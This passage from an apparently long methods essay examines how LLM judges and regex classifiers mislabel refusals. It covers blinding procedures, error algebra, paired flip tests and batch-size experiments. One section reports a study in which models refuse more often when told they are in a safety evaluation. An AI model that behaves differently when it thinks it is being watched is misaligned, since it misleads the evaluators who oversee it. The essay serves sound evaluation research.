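| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The second test is close to a real experiment with differential error. The responses in the two conditions differ only in whether they include an apology, and GPT-4 Turbo gives the apologising model a win rate 15 points higher. Blinding would not have helped, because the judge didn't need to know which model had written a response.

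Larger models were not consistently more robust to these changes, and neither were judges that agreed more with human raters. In the second test, the longer wording and the closing offer moved win rates by no more than two points, while the false source lowered them by up to eight.

Order had the largest effect there, with a shift of up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second response. If a researcher always puts the baseline response first, such a preference biases the comparison for or against the new condition. Judges that label one response at a time can't have this problem.

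These results don't translate directly into errors in a refusal rate. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and comparing two nearly identical texts makes a judge more likely to report a difference. A judge given a clear definition of refusal might well classify an apologising response as compliance, because the requested content follows the apology. A regex classifier that searches for "I'm sorry" would label all the apologising responses refusals.

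*Know Thy Judge* found that changing the style of responses raised a judge's false-negative rate, the share of harmful responses that it labels safe, by up to 0.24 on one set of responses. Suppose that 20% of responses are harmful in both conditions of an experiment, and that the second condition changes the style enough to have this effect. The reported harm rate would fall by 0.24 × 20, or 4.8 percentage points, even though the true rate is the same. A typical change of style would have a smaller effect, since 0.24 is the largest increase the study reports. The study also tested deliberate attacks on the judges, some of which made a judge label every harmful response safe.

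A judge may also prefer one kind of refusal to another. An ethical refusal cites harm or rules, and a technical refusal cites a limitation such as a lack of current data. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, used 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then compared the same pairs, also without the models' names.

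| Response | Users: wins per loss | GPT-4o: wins per loss | Llama 3 70B: wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Technical refusal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Ethical refusal | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users judged, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama judged. Those percentages exaggerate the gap, because users called far more ties than the models did. By the ratio of wins to losses, which leaves out ties, users still ranked ethical refusals last, while both models ranked them above technical refusals.

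The users had written the prompts and wanted answers, so their votes are not a correct standard for safety. But the study shows that blinding does not remove a judge's preference for certain kinds of refusal. If a new system prompt led a model to explain its refusals in ethical terms, a blinded judge asked which response is better would probably report an improvement, while users might find the responses worse. Such a preference would have less effect on a judge asked only whether the model refused.

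### A blinding procedure

The first step is to decide what the judge receives.

| Information | Give it to the judge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, condition, server settings | No | They identify the condition directly. |
| File name, row number, date | No | They often differ between conditions. |
| Labels from another judge or a person | No | They invite the judge to agree. |
| A system prompt or cue that only some conditions have | No | It identifies the condition. |
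| The user's request | Yes, in the same words for every condition | Whether a response is a refusal depends on it. |
| The response | Yes, in full | Cutting it can remove the refusal or the harmful part. |

Choosing which version of the request to show the judge takes the most thought. When the condition is a jailbreak template wrapped around a harmful request, the judge should usually see the request without the template. But some templates change the task. If the template asks for a story in which a chemist explains how to make a poison, a harmless story about a chemist fulfils the wrapped request but not the underlying one. The researcher has to decide beforehand which request responses will be judged against, and apply that decision to every condition.

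Some responses contain visible reasoning or name the model that wrote them. The researcher can remove the reasoning, provided the same rule applies to all conditions. Removing names is riskier because an edit inside a sentence can change its meaning. It is better to count how often names occur and check whether the result changes when those responses are excluded.

Next, the researcher gives each response a random identifier, stores the key to the conditions in a separate file, and shuffles the responses from all conditions together. The judge should label each response in a new conversation. If it labels 50 responses from one condition in a single conversation, earlier responses can influence later labels, and their shared style can reveal the condition. Shuffling also protects against changes in the judge during the run. If a provider updates the model halfway through, the update affects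 all conditions about equally. If the judge instead labelled one condition before the update and the other after it, the change in the judge would appear as a false effect.

The researcher should finalize the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and the rule for unclear labels, before seeing any results by condition. Otherwise it is easy to keep revising the prompt until the expected difference appears, and blinding the judge does not prevent that. Pilot responses that won't be part of the experiment are best for developing the prompt.

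Human reviewers need the same protection, which Bosco and Srinivasan gave their raters. They also shouldn't see the judge's label before giving their own.

Researchers can test the blinding by asking a language model to guess the condition from the same text the judge received. If the guesses are no better than chance, the text probably doesn't reveal the condition. If they are much better, the judge could have used the same clues, though this doesn't prove that it did.

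### What blinding can't hide

A response can reveal its condition to a blinded judge. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which supposedly blinded assessors could identify the treatment, for example because an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment. Similarly, garbled text can reveal a heavily compressed model, and consistently short answers can reveal a system prompt with an instruction to be brief.

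A condition can also change a judge's error rate without revealing anything to the judge. Suppose two versions of a model each refuse 80% of requests. In version A, 90% of the refusals are flat ("I can't help with that") and 10% are soft (they offer a safe alternative without openly declining). In version B, half are flat and half are soft. Suppose also that the generalist judge recognises 98% of flat refusals and 80% of soft ones, that the regex recognises 95% and 30%, and that neither mislabels an answer as a refusal.

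| Labeller | Reported refusal rate, version A | Reported refusal rate, version B | False difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist judge | 77.0% | 71.2% | 5.8 points |
| Regex classifier | 70.8% | 50.0% | 20.8 points |

Both labellers apply the same rule to every response, without any information about the version. A regex classifier is always blind, because its only input is the text it searches. It still produces the larger false difference here, because it depends more on wording. Comparisons between older and newer models will tend to have this problem, because newer models give fewer flat refusals.

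Detecting this kind of error requires checking the labels in each condition separately. A single validation sample drawn from all conditions gives only an average accuracy, which hides the difference between conditions, as in the example at the start of this section.

### A judge blinded to the cue but not to the language

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, studied whether models refuse more often when told they are being tested. They put one of five short cues before each request. The baseline cue said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the strongest added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. Four open models answered 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests under every cue in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, for a total of 47,880 responses.

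The judge, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, labelled each response as refusal, compliance or unusable. It received the request and the response but not the cue or the name of the model that wrote the response. With the strongest cue, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose by an average of 13.8 percentage points. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, labelled 7,200 of the responses under the same blinding, and agreement between the two judges was κ = 0.88.

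The blinding suits the main comparison, which is between cues, but it isn't perfect. A response could mention the evaluation. A model that believes it is being tested may also refuse more bluntly, making its refusals easier to recognise. A breakdown of agreement by cue would help to test for this, but the paper reports one only by language.

Garg and colleagues also state that the judge never sees the language. They can only have withheld a language label, since a judge that reads a Telugu request and response still sees the language. To hide it, they would have had to translate everything into one language first. Translation introduces errors, probably more in some languages than in others, so it could replace one source of differential error with another.

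The judge's accuracy does seem to vary by language. A native speaker of each Indian language reviewed 320 of its labels.

| Language | Labels the reviewer accepted | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95.6% | 0.91 |
| Kannada | 94.1% | 0.88 |
| Bengali | 93.4% | 0.87 |
| Tamil | 92.8% | 0.85 |
| Telugu | 78.8% | 0.56 |

In Telugu, the reviewer rejected 68 labels, all for responses that the judge called refusals and the reviewer called compliance. The second judge agreed with the first on 93.9% of Telugu responses, about the same as in other languages. Either the two language models shared a mistake or this reviewer had a looser standard for compliance. Four requests account for 46 of the 68 disputes. Each request had 20 reviewed responses, so the other 12 requests produced 22 disputes in 240 responses, or 9%, not far from the rate in other languages. The problem may therefore lie in a few requests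 and not in the judge's understanding of Telugu.

Even so, it affects comparisons between languages. Averaging the published rates gives the following refusal rates for harmful requests.

| Cue | English | Five Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| Explicit safety test | 88.3% | 89.4% |

The paper's conclusion that the test cue brings refusals in the Indian languages level with English depends on a baseline gap of less than three points. If the Telugu reviewer was right and the judge overcounted refusals in Telugu by 21 points (68 of 320), this alone would raise the average for the five languages by about four points. The reviewed sample included harmless requests and covered few harmful ones, so the true size of the error could be quite different, but such an error could easily hide or create a three-point gap. The cue's 13.8-point effect is much less vulnerable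 to this error because it comes from comparing responses in the same language.

The researchers also limited the length of each response, which affected some languages more than others. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the limit cut off none of the English responses to harmful requests but 20.0% of those in Telugu and 21.6% in Kannada. The labelling rule counts a response without substantive help as a refusal, so it could mislabel a response that was cut off before reaching the help.

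The human reviewers were not blinded to the judge's label. They saw it and marked it correct or incorrect. A reviewer who is unsure will probably accept the label, so the agreement figures may be too high. The paper lists this among its limitations.

Comparing the two blinded judges also tests how much the results depend on the choice of judge. Both labelled the same subset, half of it responses to harmful requests.

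| Comparison | Change in refusals, Gemma 4 | Change in refusals, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit safety test and baseline | +16.2 (10.6 to 22.5) | +13.7 (8.7 to 19.2) |
| Notice of routine logging and baseline | +2.9 (0.1 to 6.2) | +0.7 (−2.0 to 3.6) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points. Both judges detect the large effect. For the small effect, the interval barely excludes zero with Gemma, and the estimate is close to zero with GPT-6 Luna, even though the judges agreed with a κ of 0.88 and both were blind to the cue.

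### Conflicting accounts of one study's labels

Blinding a judge only matters if that judge produced the labels. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of how serving settings affect refusals. One, the composition study, tested whether a model's response to a request depends on which other requests the server processes at the same time. The paper gives two accounts of how that study labelled its responses.

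An appendix describes a blinded language-model judge, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which received only the request and the response, not the other requests in the batch. According to the limitations section, the composition study relied on regex patterns rather than a judge.

The study's original report supports the second account. *Cross-Request Safety Leakage Under Continuous Batching* (Banterhearts Research Lab, 2026) lists three rule-based classifiers as its scoring method and states several times that nobody ran a language-model judge. It dates from March 2026, two months before the paper, so a judge could have labelled the responses in between, but the matching counts make this unlikely. In three of its conditions, the original report counts 8 of 9, 9 of 10 and 11 of 12 changes as towards unsafe. These add up to 28 of 31, the same figure as in the later paper. A new judge would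 almost certainly have changed at least one of those labels.

The published results therefore seem to rest on regex labels. These are just as blind, since the regex had no access to the other requests either, but a reader should expect different errors. A small change in wording can stop a refusal from matching any listed phrase, and the regex then records a change in behaviour. In a related study that the paper also covers, a single reviewer read 63 apparent changes and judged only 17 of them genuine.

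The judge in the appendix might not have been an improvement. In *Technical Report 138 v2*, a Qwen 2.5 judge of the same size seems to have labeled almost every response a refusal, and blinding doesn't correct that.

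## How labelling error shrinks or invents a difference

A judge that errs equally often in both conditions of an experiment makes the difference between them look smaller than it is. If the error rates differ between conditions (differential error), the judge can also create a difference, hide one or reverse its direction. Simple algebra gives the size of each effect.

### Equal error in both conditions

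Let p be the true refusal rate in one condition. The judge returns "refused" for the true refusals that it recognises and for the other responses that it mislabels, so the observed refusal rate q is

q = sensitivity·p + (1 − specificity)(1 − p) = J·p + (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in conditions A and B, the last term cancels when we subtract one observed rate from the other:

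qA − qB = J·(pA − pB)

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.82, its J is 0.64, and a true fall of 5 percentage points would appear as a fall of 3.2 points. The regex classifier in Campbell and colleagues' cybersecurity study had a J of about 0.66, so the same fall would appear as about 3.3 points.

Medical statisticians worked this out in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1954, Bross considered a mental health survey too large for every respondent to see a psychiatrist, so a questionnaire had to replace the diagnosis, with errors in both directions. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), give the formula above for disease rates in two populations and credit it to a 1956 paper by Rubin and colleagues. They found that when the error rates are the same in both populations, misclassification never exaggerates the difference, apart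 from chance variation in sampling, and preserves its direction as long as each error rate is below 50%.

It also doesn't cause extra false alarms, because a true difference of zero gives an expected observed difference of zero. What the study loses is power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at a 5% significance threshold. Such a study would detect the expected effect four times in five, and would report an effect one time in twenty if none existed. The number of independent responses needed in each condition is then about

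n = 7.85 × [qA(1 − qA) + qB(1 − qB)] / (qA − qB)²

where 7.85 comes from the two conventions, as (1.960 + 0.842)². The table applies this to an invented experiment in which the refusal rate falls from 80% to 75%.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Observed fall (points) | Responses needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 1,090 |
| 0.975 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 1,260 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1,970 |
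| 0.82 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 3,350 |
| 0.71 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 8,420 |

The required sample size grows faster than the difference shrinks because the formula divides by the square of the difference. At a J of 0.64, the smaller difference alone multiplies the required sample by 1/0.64², or about 2.4. The rest of the increase comes from the observed rates, which are closer to 50% than the true rates and so vary more from sample to sample.

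Smaller effects soon become impractical to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% takes about 25,600 responses per condition with perfect labels and 82,000 with the 0.82 judge. Many refusal benchmarks have only a few hundred prompts. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study has 80% power to find. With 500 responses per condition, it is a fall of 7.5 points from 80% with perfect labels and 13 points with that judge.

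J determines how much the measured difference shrinks, but the required sample size also depends on which kind of error the judge makes. With a J of 0.64, detecting the fall in refusal rate from 80% to 75% takes about 1,890 responses per condition if the judge's only errors are labelling other responses as refusals. It takes about 3,830 if its only errors are missed refusals.

A hospital trial shows the same loss of power with a real classifier. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, trained a language model to detect, from patients' notes, whether a doctor had discussed the goals of treatment with them. The original sample size calculation for the trial of 2,512 patients had ignored labelling error. With perfect labels, the smallest difference the trial could detect was 5.4 points. With the classifier's sensitivity of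 82.5% and specificity of 89.2%, it was 7.6 points, close to 5.4 divided by the J of 0.717. The team decided to have people check the passages that the classifier flagged, which removed the false positives and reduced the smallest detectable difference to 5.7 points.

Researchers can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed difference by J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an estimator. The correction doesn't restore the lost power, because dividing by J also multiplies the sampling variance by 1/J², as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

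The derivation assumes that the researcher knows which condition produced each response. Gullen and colleagues showed that mistakes about the condition shrink the difference further. If labelling errors affect 10% of cases in each direction, 80% of the difference remains. If the researcher also assigns 10% of each of two equal groups to the wrong group, 64% remains.

Such mistakes are unlikely when the conditions are two model versions, but they can matter in experiments on server settings. In the composition study from the previous section, Kadadekar could verify only 22.1% of the intended shared processing between requests. In the worst case, if none of the unverified requests shared processing as intended, a real effect would appear at about a fifth of its size. The study's stated minimum detectable effect of 4.7 points would then correspond to a true effect of about 21 points.

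### Why κ can't supply the correction

As shown earlier, a κ of about 0.4 can come from two mediocre labellers or from a near-perfect judge and a poor regex. The table shows how a true 5-point fall would appear with each pair of labellers if their errors are independent.

| Pair of labellers | κ at 50% refusals | κ at 80% refusals | Observed fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with J = 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 3.2 with either |
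| Judge with J = 0.95, regex with J = 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4.75 with the judge, 2.1 with the regex |

In the second pair, the judge's estimate is 4.75 points, close enough to the true 5 that it needs little correction. A researcher who assumed two mediocre labellers and divided both estimates by 0.64 would turn the judge's 4.75 into 7.4, well above the true difference, and the regex's 2.1 into 3.3, which is still too low. An experimenter planning the study would also need to know which case applied, since the judge needs 1,260 responses per condition and the regex needs 8,420.

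### Error that differs between conditions

Now suppose that the true refusal rate p is the same in both conditions but the judge's accuracy is not. The observed difference is entirely false, and its size is

qA − qB = p·(sensitivity in A − sensitivity in B) − (1 − p)·(specificity in A − specificity in B)

The effect of each kind of labelling error is proportional to the number of responses in which it can occur. Suppose specificity or sensitivity is 3 percentage points lower in condition B.

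| Change in condition B | False change at 80% refusals | False change at 10% refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity 3 points lower | +0.6 points | +2.7 points |
| Sensitivity 3 points lower | −2.4 points | −0.3 points |

A drop in specificity therefore does the most harm in tests with harmless prompts, because most of the responses are answers that the judge could mistake for refusals. A drop in sensitivity does the most harm in tests with openly malicious prompts.

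Collecting more responses makes the false difference more likely to pass the 5% significance threshold. The next table gives this probability for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 in both conditions and a specificity of 0.90 in A and 0.87 in B. If the judge were equally accurate in both conditions, every cell would be about 5%.

| Responses per condition | Chance of a false finding at 80% refusals | Chance of a false finding at 10% refusals |
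|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 7% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 16% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 87% | over 99% |

So the large samples needed to detect small effects also make small differences in judge accuracy between conditions look like effects. Ruling out these differences takes a lot of hand-labelling. To detect a fall in specificity from 0.90 to 0.87 with the usual 80% power, researchers would have to label about 1,770 true non-refusals from each condition. Most of the validation samples described earlier contain a few hundred responses in total.

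Differential error can also hide a real effect. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues, in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology* (1980), warn that the effect on power may be "dramatic" if sensitivity and specificity change even slightly as the true rate changes. In the example with the 0.82 judge, suppose sensitivity rises to 0.86 in the second condition, perhaps because the remaining refusals are blunter. The observed rate then falls only from 69.2% to 69.0%, although the true rate falls by 5 points.

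*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates an experiment in which a judge that favours long answers compares two versions of a writing assistant. The newer version is better by 1.5 points out of 25 but writes shorter answers. The judge's preference for length cancels the gain almost exactly, even though its scores agree well with human ones (0.83, where 1 is perfect).

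#### A real case of reversed differences

Fiedler provides evidence from real data, comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject | True difference | According to Mistral Large | According to Gemma 4 31B |
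|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |

In biology, both judges ranked the weaker model first, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers in the labelled sample but only 75% of Gemma's. Error that is equal across models can't reverse a difference unless J is negative, but the error here was unequal, so Gullen and colleagues' reassuring result doesn't apply.

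The two accurate results in the table are no more reassuring. Mistral Large's J for law was 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other. If its error rates had been the same for both models, a J that low would have shrunk the 2.6-point difference to less than half a point. Its estimate of 2.5 points was close because it overrated both models by similar amounts, which Fiedler calls a coincidence.

These judges assessed correctness, and some had a much lower J than a good refusal judge would. The size of the errors therefore doesn't carry over to refusal experiments, though the mechanism does.

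#### Checks that can miss it

Fiedler proposes treating a difference in J between conditions as a warning sign, but adds that equal values don't show that the comparison is sound. In the example at the start of the previous section, J was 0.85 in both conditions, yet the judge's labels showed a false difference because sensitivity fell while specificity rose. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately between conditions.

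Under the stricter condition in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), estimates are unbiased only if labelling errors average zero in every group, including the treatment and comparator groups. In a refusal experiment, false refusals and missed refusals would have to cancel within each condition. Equal error rates don't guarantee this, as the shrinkage from 5 points to 3.2 shows.

A high κ with human labels gives limited protection against false findings. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on raw judge labels gave false findings 5% of the time, as expected, when the judge was unbiased. With a biased judge, the rate could reach about 37% even at a κ of 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. That rate depends on the bias Arawjo built into the simulation. For numerical ratings, the risk was often highest when agreement was high, probably because a judge with little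 random noise agrees better with people but also makes any constant bias easier to detect.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. The study used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the models' labels and the original human ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and small models in about half. Missed effects were more common than invented ones, as we would expect if shrinkage was the more frequent problem. The error rate approached 70% for results near the significance threshold, where many small effects in safety experiments would fall. A model's labelling accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

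### The same prompt under both conditions

Many experiments run each prompt under both conditions and count the prompts whose label changes, called flips. This removes much of the variation between prompts, because a request that nearly every model refuses will usually get the same label twice. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one.

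The standard significance test for paired labels is McNemar's. Let b be the number of prompts whose label changes from "refused" to "complied", and c the number that change the other way. If the condition doesn't affect the refusal rate, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Prompts that keep their label don't enter the formula.

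In a paired comparison, a regex classifier gives the same label to a response that is word for word identical in both conditions, so even a wrong label can't create a flip. A language-model judge may give the two copies different labels. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each question to its judges 50 times and found a mean flip rate of 14%. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. Refusal labels are probably steadier than those verdicts, but a judge that changed its label for just 1% of 9,000 unchanged responses would still add 90 false flips. Researchers can avoid these by labelling each distinct text once and copying the label to its duplicates.

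Other false flips occur when a response changes in wording but not in substance. Suppose 10% of responses change between conditions, none of them from a refusal to an answer or the reverse, and 5% of the changed responses get a new, wrong label. Then 0.5% of all pairs (0.10 × 0.05) flip falsely, which is 50 false flips in an experiment with 10,000 prompts.

True flips can easily be rarer than false ones. Suppose another 20 prompts (0.2%) truly change between refusal and compliance, close to the 0.16% that Kadadekar estimates for one serving experiment after human review. The table shows how the false flips affect McNemar's test. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as uneven as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

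| Flips in 10,000 pairs | Refused to complied (b) | Complied to refused (c) | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true flips only | 16 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.007 |
| 20 true flips and 50 evenly split false ones | 41 | 29 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| 50 unevenly split false flips, no true ones | 40 | 10 | 18.0 | 0.00002 |

Evenly split false flips leave b − c at 12 but raise b + c from 20 to 70, so a real effect is no longer significant. They also raise the number of prompts needed. For a paired design, Kotawala's formula is equivalent to

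N = 7.85 × (share of pairs that flip − d²) / d²

where d is the net change, (b − c)/N. With a net change of 0.12%, as in the table, the experiment needs about 10,900 prompts if only the true flips occur and about 38,100 if the false ones occur too.

In epidemiology, Greenland's *The effect of misclassification in matched-pair case-control studies* (1982) showed that the same amount of error can cause more bias and a greater loss of power in matched pairs than in unmatched groups, and that the extra bias depends on how closely the pairs match. Closely matched pairs seldom truly differ, so errors make up a larger share of the observed differences. Greenland's result concerns errors in recording people's exposures, but ratios of flips behave the same way. In the table, adding the evenly split false flips lowers the ratio of b to c from 4 to 1.4 but doesn't change the difference b − c.

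The last row of the table is more dangerous because there is no real effect. If the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, it is as likely to err on one response in a pair as on the other, so false flips split evenly. They become uneven if, for example, the new condition makes refusals softer and a regex misses more of them. With 1,000 prompts and the same rates, the test would compare 4 flips with 1, and the difference would not be significant. With 10,000 prompts, it would be highly significant even though there is still no real effect.

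Keeping only the prompts that the judge labelled "refused" at baseline also means that every flip has to go towards compliance. McNemar's test doesn't apply to such a sample, because it assumes that flips can go either way.

Researchers can test whether a judge favours one label by rewording responses without changing their meaning. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) does this for judges that look for bias in text. It takes each judge's label for the clean text as the baseline, adds noise to the text, and tests whether labels flip from "neutral" to "biased" as often as they flip from "biased" to "neutral". Researchers could test a refusal judge the same way by rewording a set of refusals and answers and counting the flips in each direction.

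When flips are few, whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on which version of McNemar's test is used. In Kotawala's example, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the p-value was 0.049 with the standard test and 0.054 with the exact one. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional test has noticeably less power than the standard one, while a compromise called the mid-p test has almost as much. All three versions rely on the labels being correct, so they count false flips the same as true ones.

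## Studies of small and large changes in refusal

Labelling error matters most when the effect is small. Kadadekar's paper on batching tests for changes in fewer than one response in a hundred, and its estimate fell by about three-quarters after one person read the flagged responses. Kadadekar's study of compressed models reports drops in refusal of up to 68 percentage points, and the largest of these are clear whichever labeller is used.

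### Refusals that change with batch size

A server can process several requests together, as a batch, which is much faster. In one test in *Technical Report 138 v2*, a small Llama model completed about 1.8 responses per second when it handled requests one at a time and 47.5 in batches of 32. The requests share no text, but the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can slightly change the total. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects every later token. In an example from *Conclusive Report 138-143*, Llama 3.2 3B refused to explain lock picking when the server processed the request alone but explained it when the request was in a batch of eight.

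Kadadekar's first batching study kept the prompts and models fixed and used greedy decoding (temperature 0). It produced 31,410 scored responses from Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Test | Responses | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 17,154 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 requests at once |
| Neighbours | 5,616 | the kind of request sharing the batch |
| Compression and load | 5,940 | bits per number, and simultaneous requests |
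| Explicit batches | 2,700 | prompts sent as a single list, so that the server had to batch them |

The main result comes from the batch-size test, which used 468 safety prompts and 485 control questions on general knowledge and science. Comparing each larger batch with a batch of one gives 7,020 safety pairs and 7,275 control pairs. The label changed in 0.51% of the safety pairs (36 flips) and 0.14% of the control pairs (10 flips).

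The control is meant to show whether batching affects safety more than it affects everything else. The three rule-based programs described earlier score the safety responses, while a fourth scores the control responses by checking only the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Kadadekar argues that the comparison is fair because one pipeline scored both kinds of prompt, but a letter is much easier to identify than a refusal. If small changes in wording change the safety scores more often than the control scores, safety flips will outnumber control flips even when the model is equally stable on both.

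### Which flips were genuine

The software first found 49 safety flips, 41 in the batch-size test and 8 in the explicit batches. The correction for curly apostrophes described earlier removed five, all from a single prompt counted at several batch sizes.

| Task | Flips before correction | Flips after correction | Of these, towards unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 12 | 12 | 8 |
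| TruthfulQA | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| BBQ | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 49 | 44 | 26 |

After the correction, no flips remained on openly harmful requests, and 12 of the 44 flips were on refusal tasks. *Technical Report 138 v2* still gives some statistics for the uncorrected set, including that 13 of 17 flips on refusal tasks went towards unsafe (p = 0.049). Without the five false flips, the count is 8 of 12 (p = 0.39). For all 44 flips, the p-value is 0.29, so the corrected data give no good evidence that batching pushes these models in one direction.

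One person then read 63 apparent flips and judged 17 genuine. In the other 46, the label had changed but the behaviour had not, often because the model had reworded a refusal. Kadadekar concludes that the genuine rate is about 0.16%. That doesn't follow from the 0.51% in the same paper:

0.51% × 17/63 = 0.14%

*Conclusive Report 138-143* obtains 0.16% by multiplying 17/63 by 0.6%, which seems to be the flip rate before the apostrophe correction (41/7,020 = 0.58%). That rate is the right one to use if the 63 flips included the five false ones. If they didn't, the better estimate is 0.14%.

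The corrected software found 44 safety flips in two of the four tests, and *Technical Report 138 v2* states that no person had reviewed them. The later human review covered 63 flips. *Conclusive Report 138-143* conflates the two counts, describing a reviewer who classified "the remaining 44 candidates" and then giving the result as 17 of 63. It also states that 26 of 44 genuine flips were towards unsafe, which is impossible if only 17 were genuine. The additional flips might come from the other tests or from the later rerun, but the description of the review doesn't explain them.

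The calculation assumes that the 63 flips resemble the 36 in the batch-size test. If all 17 genuine flips were among those 36, the rate would be 17/7,020, or 0.24%. If few were, the rate would be well below 0.14%. The reviewer worked alone, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

The review could remove false flips but not find missed ones. When the batch size changed, 6% to 9% of responses changed in wording (roughly 400 to 670 safety pairs), and nearly all of them kept their label. Some of these pairs could still contain a real change, because the regex would have labelled both responses "complied" if a model declined without a stock phrase in one condition and answered in the other. A reviewer would have to read a sample of the unflagged pairs to check for such cases.

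At a genuine rate of 0.14% to 0.16%, safety labels change about as often as control labels, and most of the original excess disappears. The excess seemed to return in a rerun with 7,257 responses, where 27 of 1,605 safety pairs (1.68%) and 5 of 1,200 control pairs (0.42%) flipped, but the rerun used prompts chosen partly because they had flipped before or had scored near the borderline. This selection favours both prompts to which the model responds inconsistently and prompts that the scorers mislabel. Based on the published rates for each task, only about 5 of the 27 safety flips involved refusal.

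### Fifteen models

Kadadekar then extended the test to more models, collecting 127,224 records. The first seven models again had more safety flips than control flips, with a ratio of 1.36. The ratio was 0.78 for eight more models and 0.94 for the 15 models in the pooled analysis, which therefore showed no excess of safety flips. The direction of the flips also reversed, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

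This is good evidence against a general rule that batching weakens safety first. It is much weaker evidence about the true number of flips, because the final dataset has only unreviewed regex labels. If 73% of the safety flips were false, as in the 63 reviewed cases, and all the control flips were genuine, the ratio would be about 0.25, and the models would be about four times as stable on safety as on general knowledge. Nobody knows whether the 73% applies here, but a ratio near 1 does not show that the labels are correct.

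The flip rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% between models, and it rose with the share of responses that changed in wording (correlation 0.91). Kadadekar recommends using the rate of wording changes, which is easy to measure, as a warning sign. This may be useful, but labelling error would produce the same correlation, because the regex has more chances to mislabel a response when a model rewords more of them.

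### Mixed batches

The composition study, first published by Banterhearts Research Lab, kept the batch size at eight and varied the seven requests batched with each safety prompt. Three models answered the 468 safety prompts alone and alongside four kinds of requests, such as seven harmless requests or seven jailbreaks. The study found no overall effect and reported a minimum detectable effect of 4.7 points. However, 28 of the 31 flips in three of the conditions were towards unsafe.

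The apparent contradiction between the two findings comes mostly from how the researchers grouped the data. Each model had only two to four flips per condition. Even if all four flips go the same way, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125, so the tests for single models could not have reached significance. In the condition with the most flips, 11 of the 12 flips across all three models were towards unsafe, which gives a p-value of 0.006 on the same test. The net change is 10 responses in 1,404, or 0.7 percentage points.

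The 4.7-point figure also seems not to account for the pairing. It is close to the result of the formula for two independent groups, with 1,404 responses in each and about three-quarters labelled safe. With only 12 flips in 1,404 pairs, the formula for paired data gives about 0.7 points. The study was therefore more sensitive than reported, at least to an effect on the labels it used.

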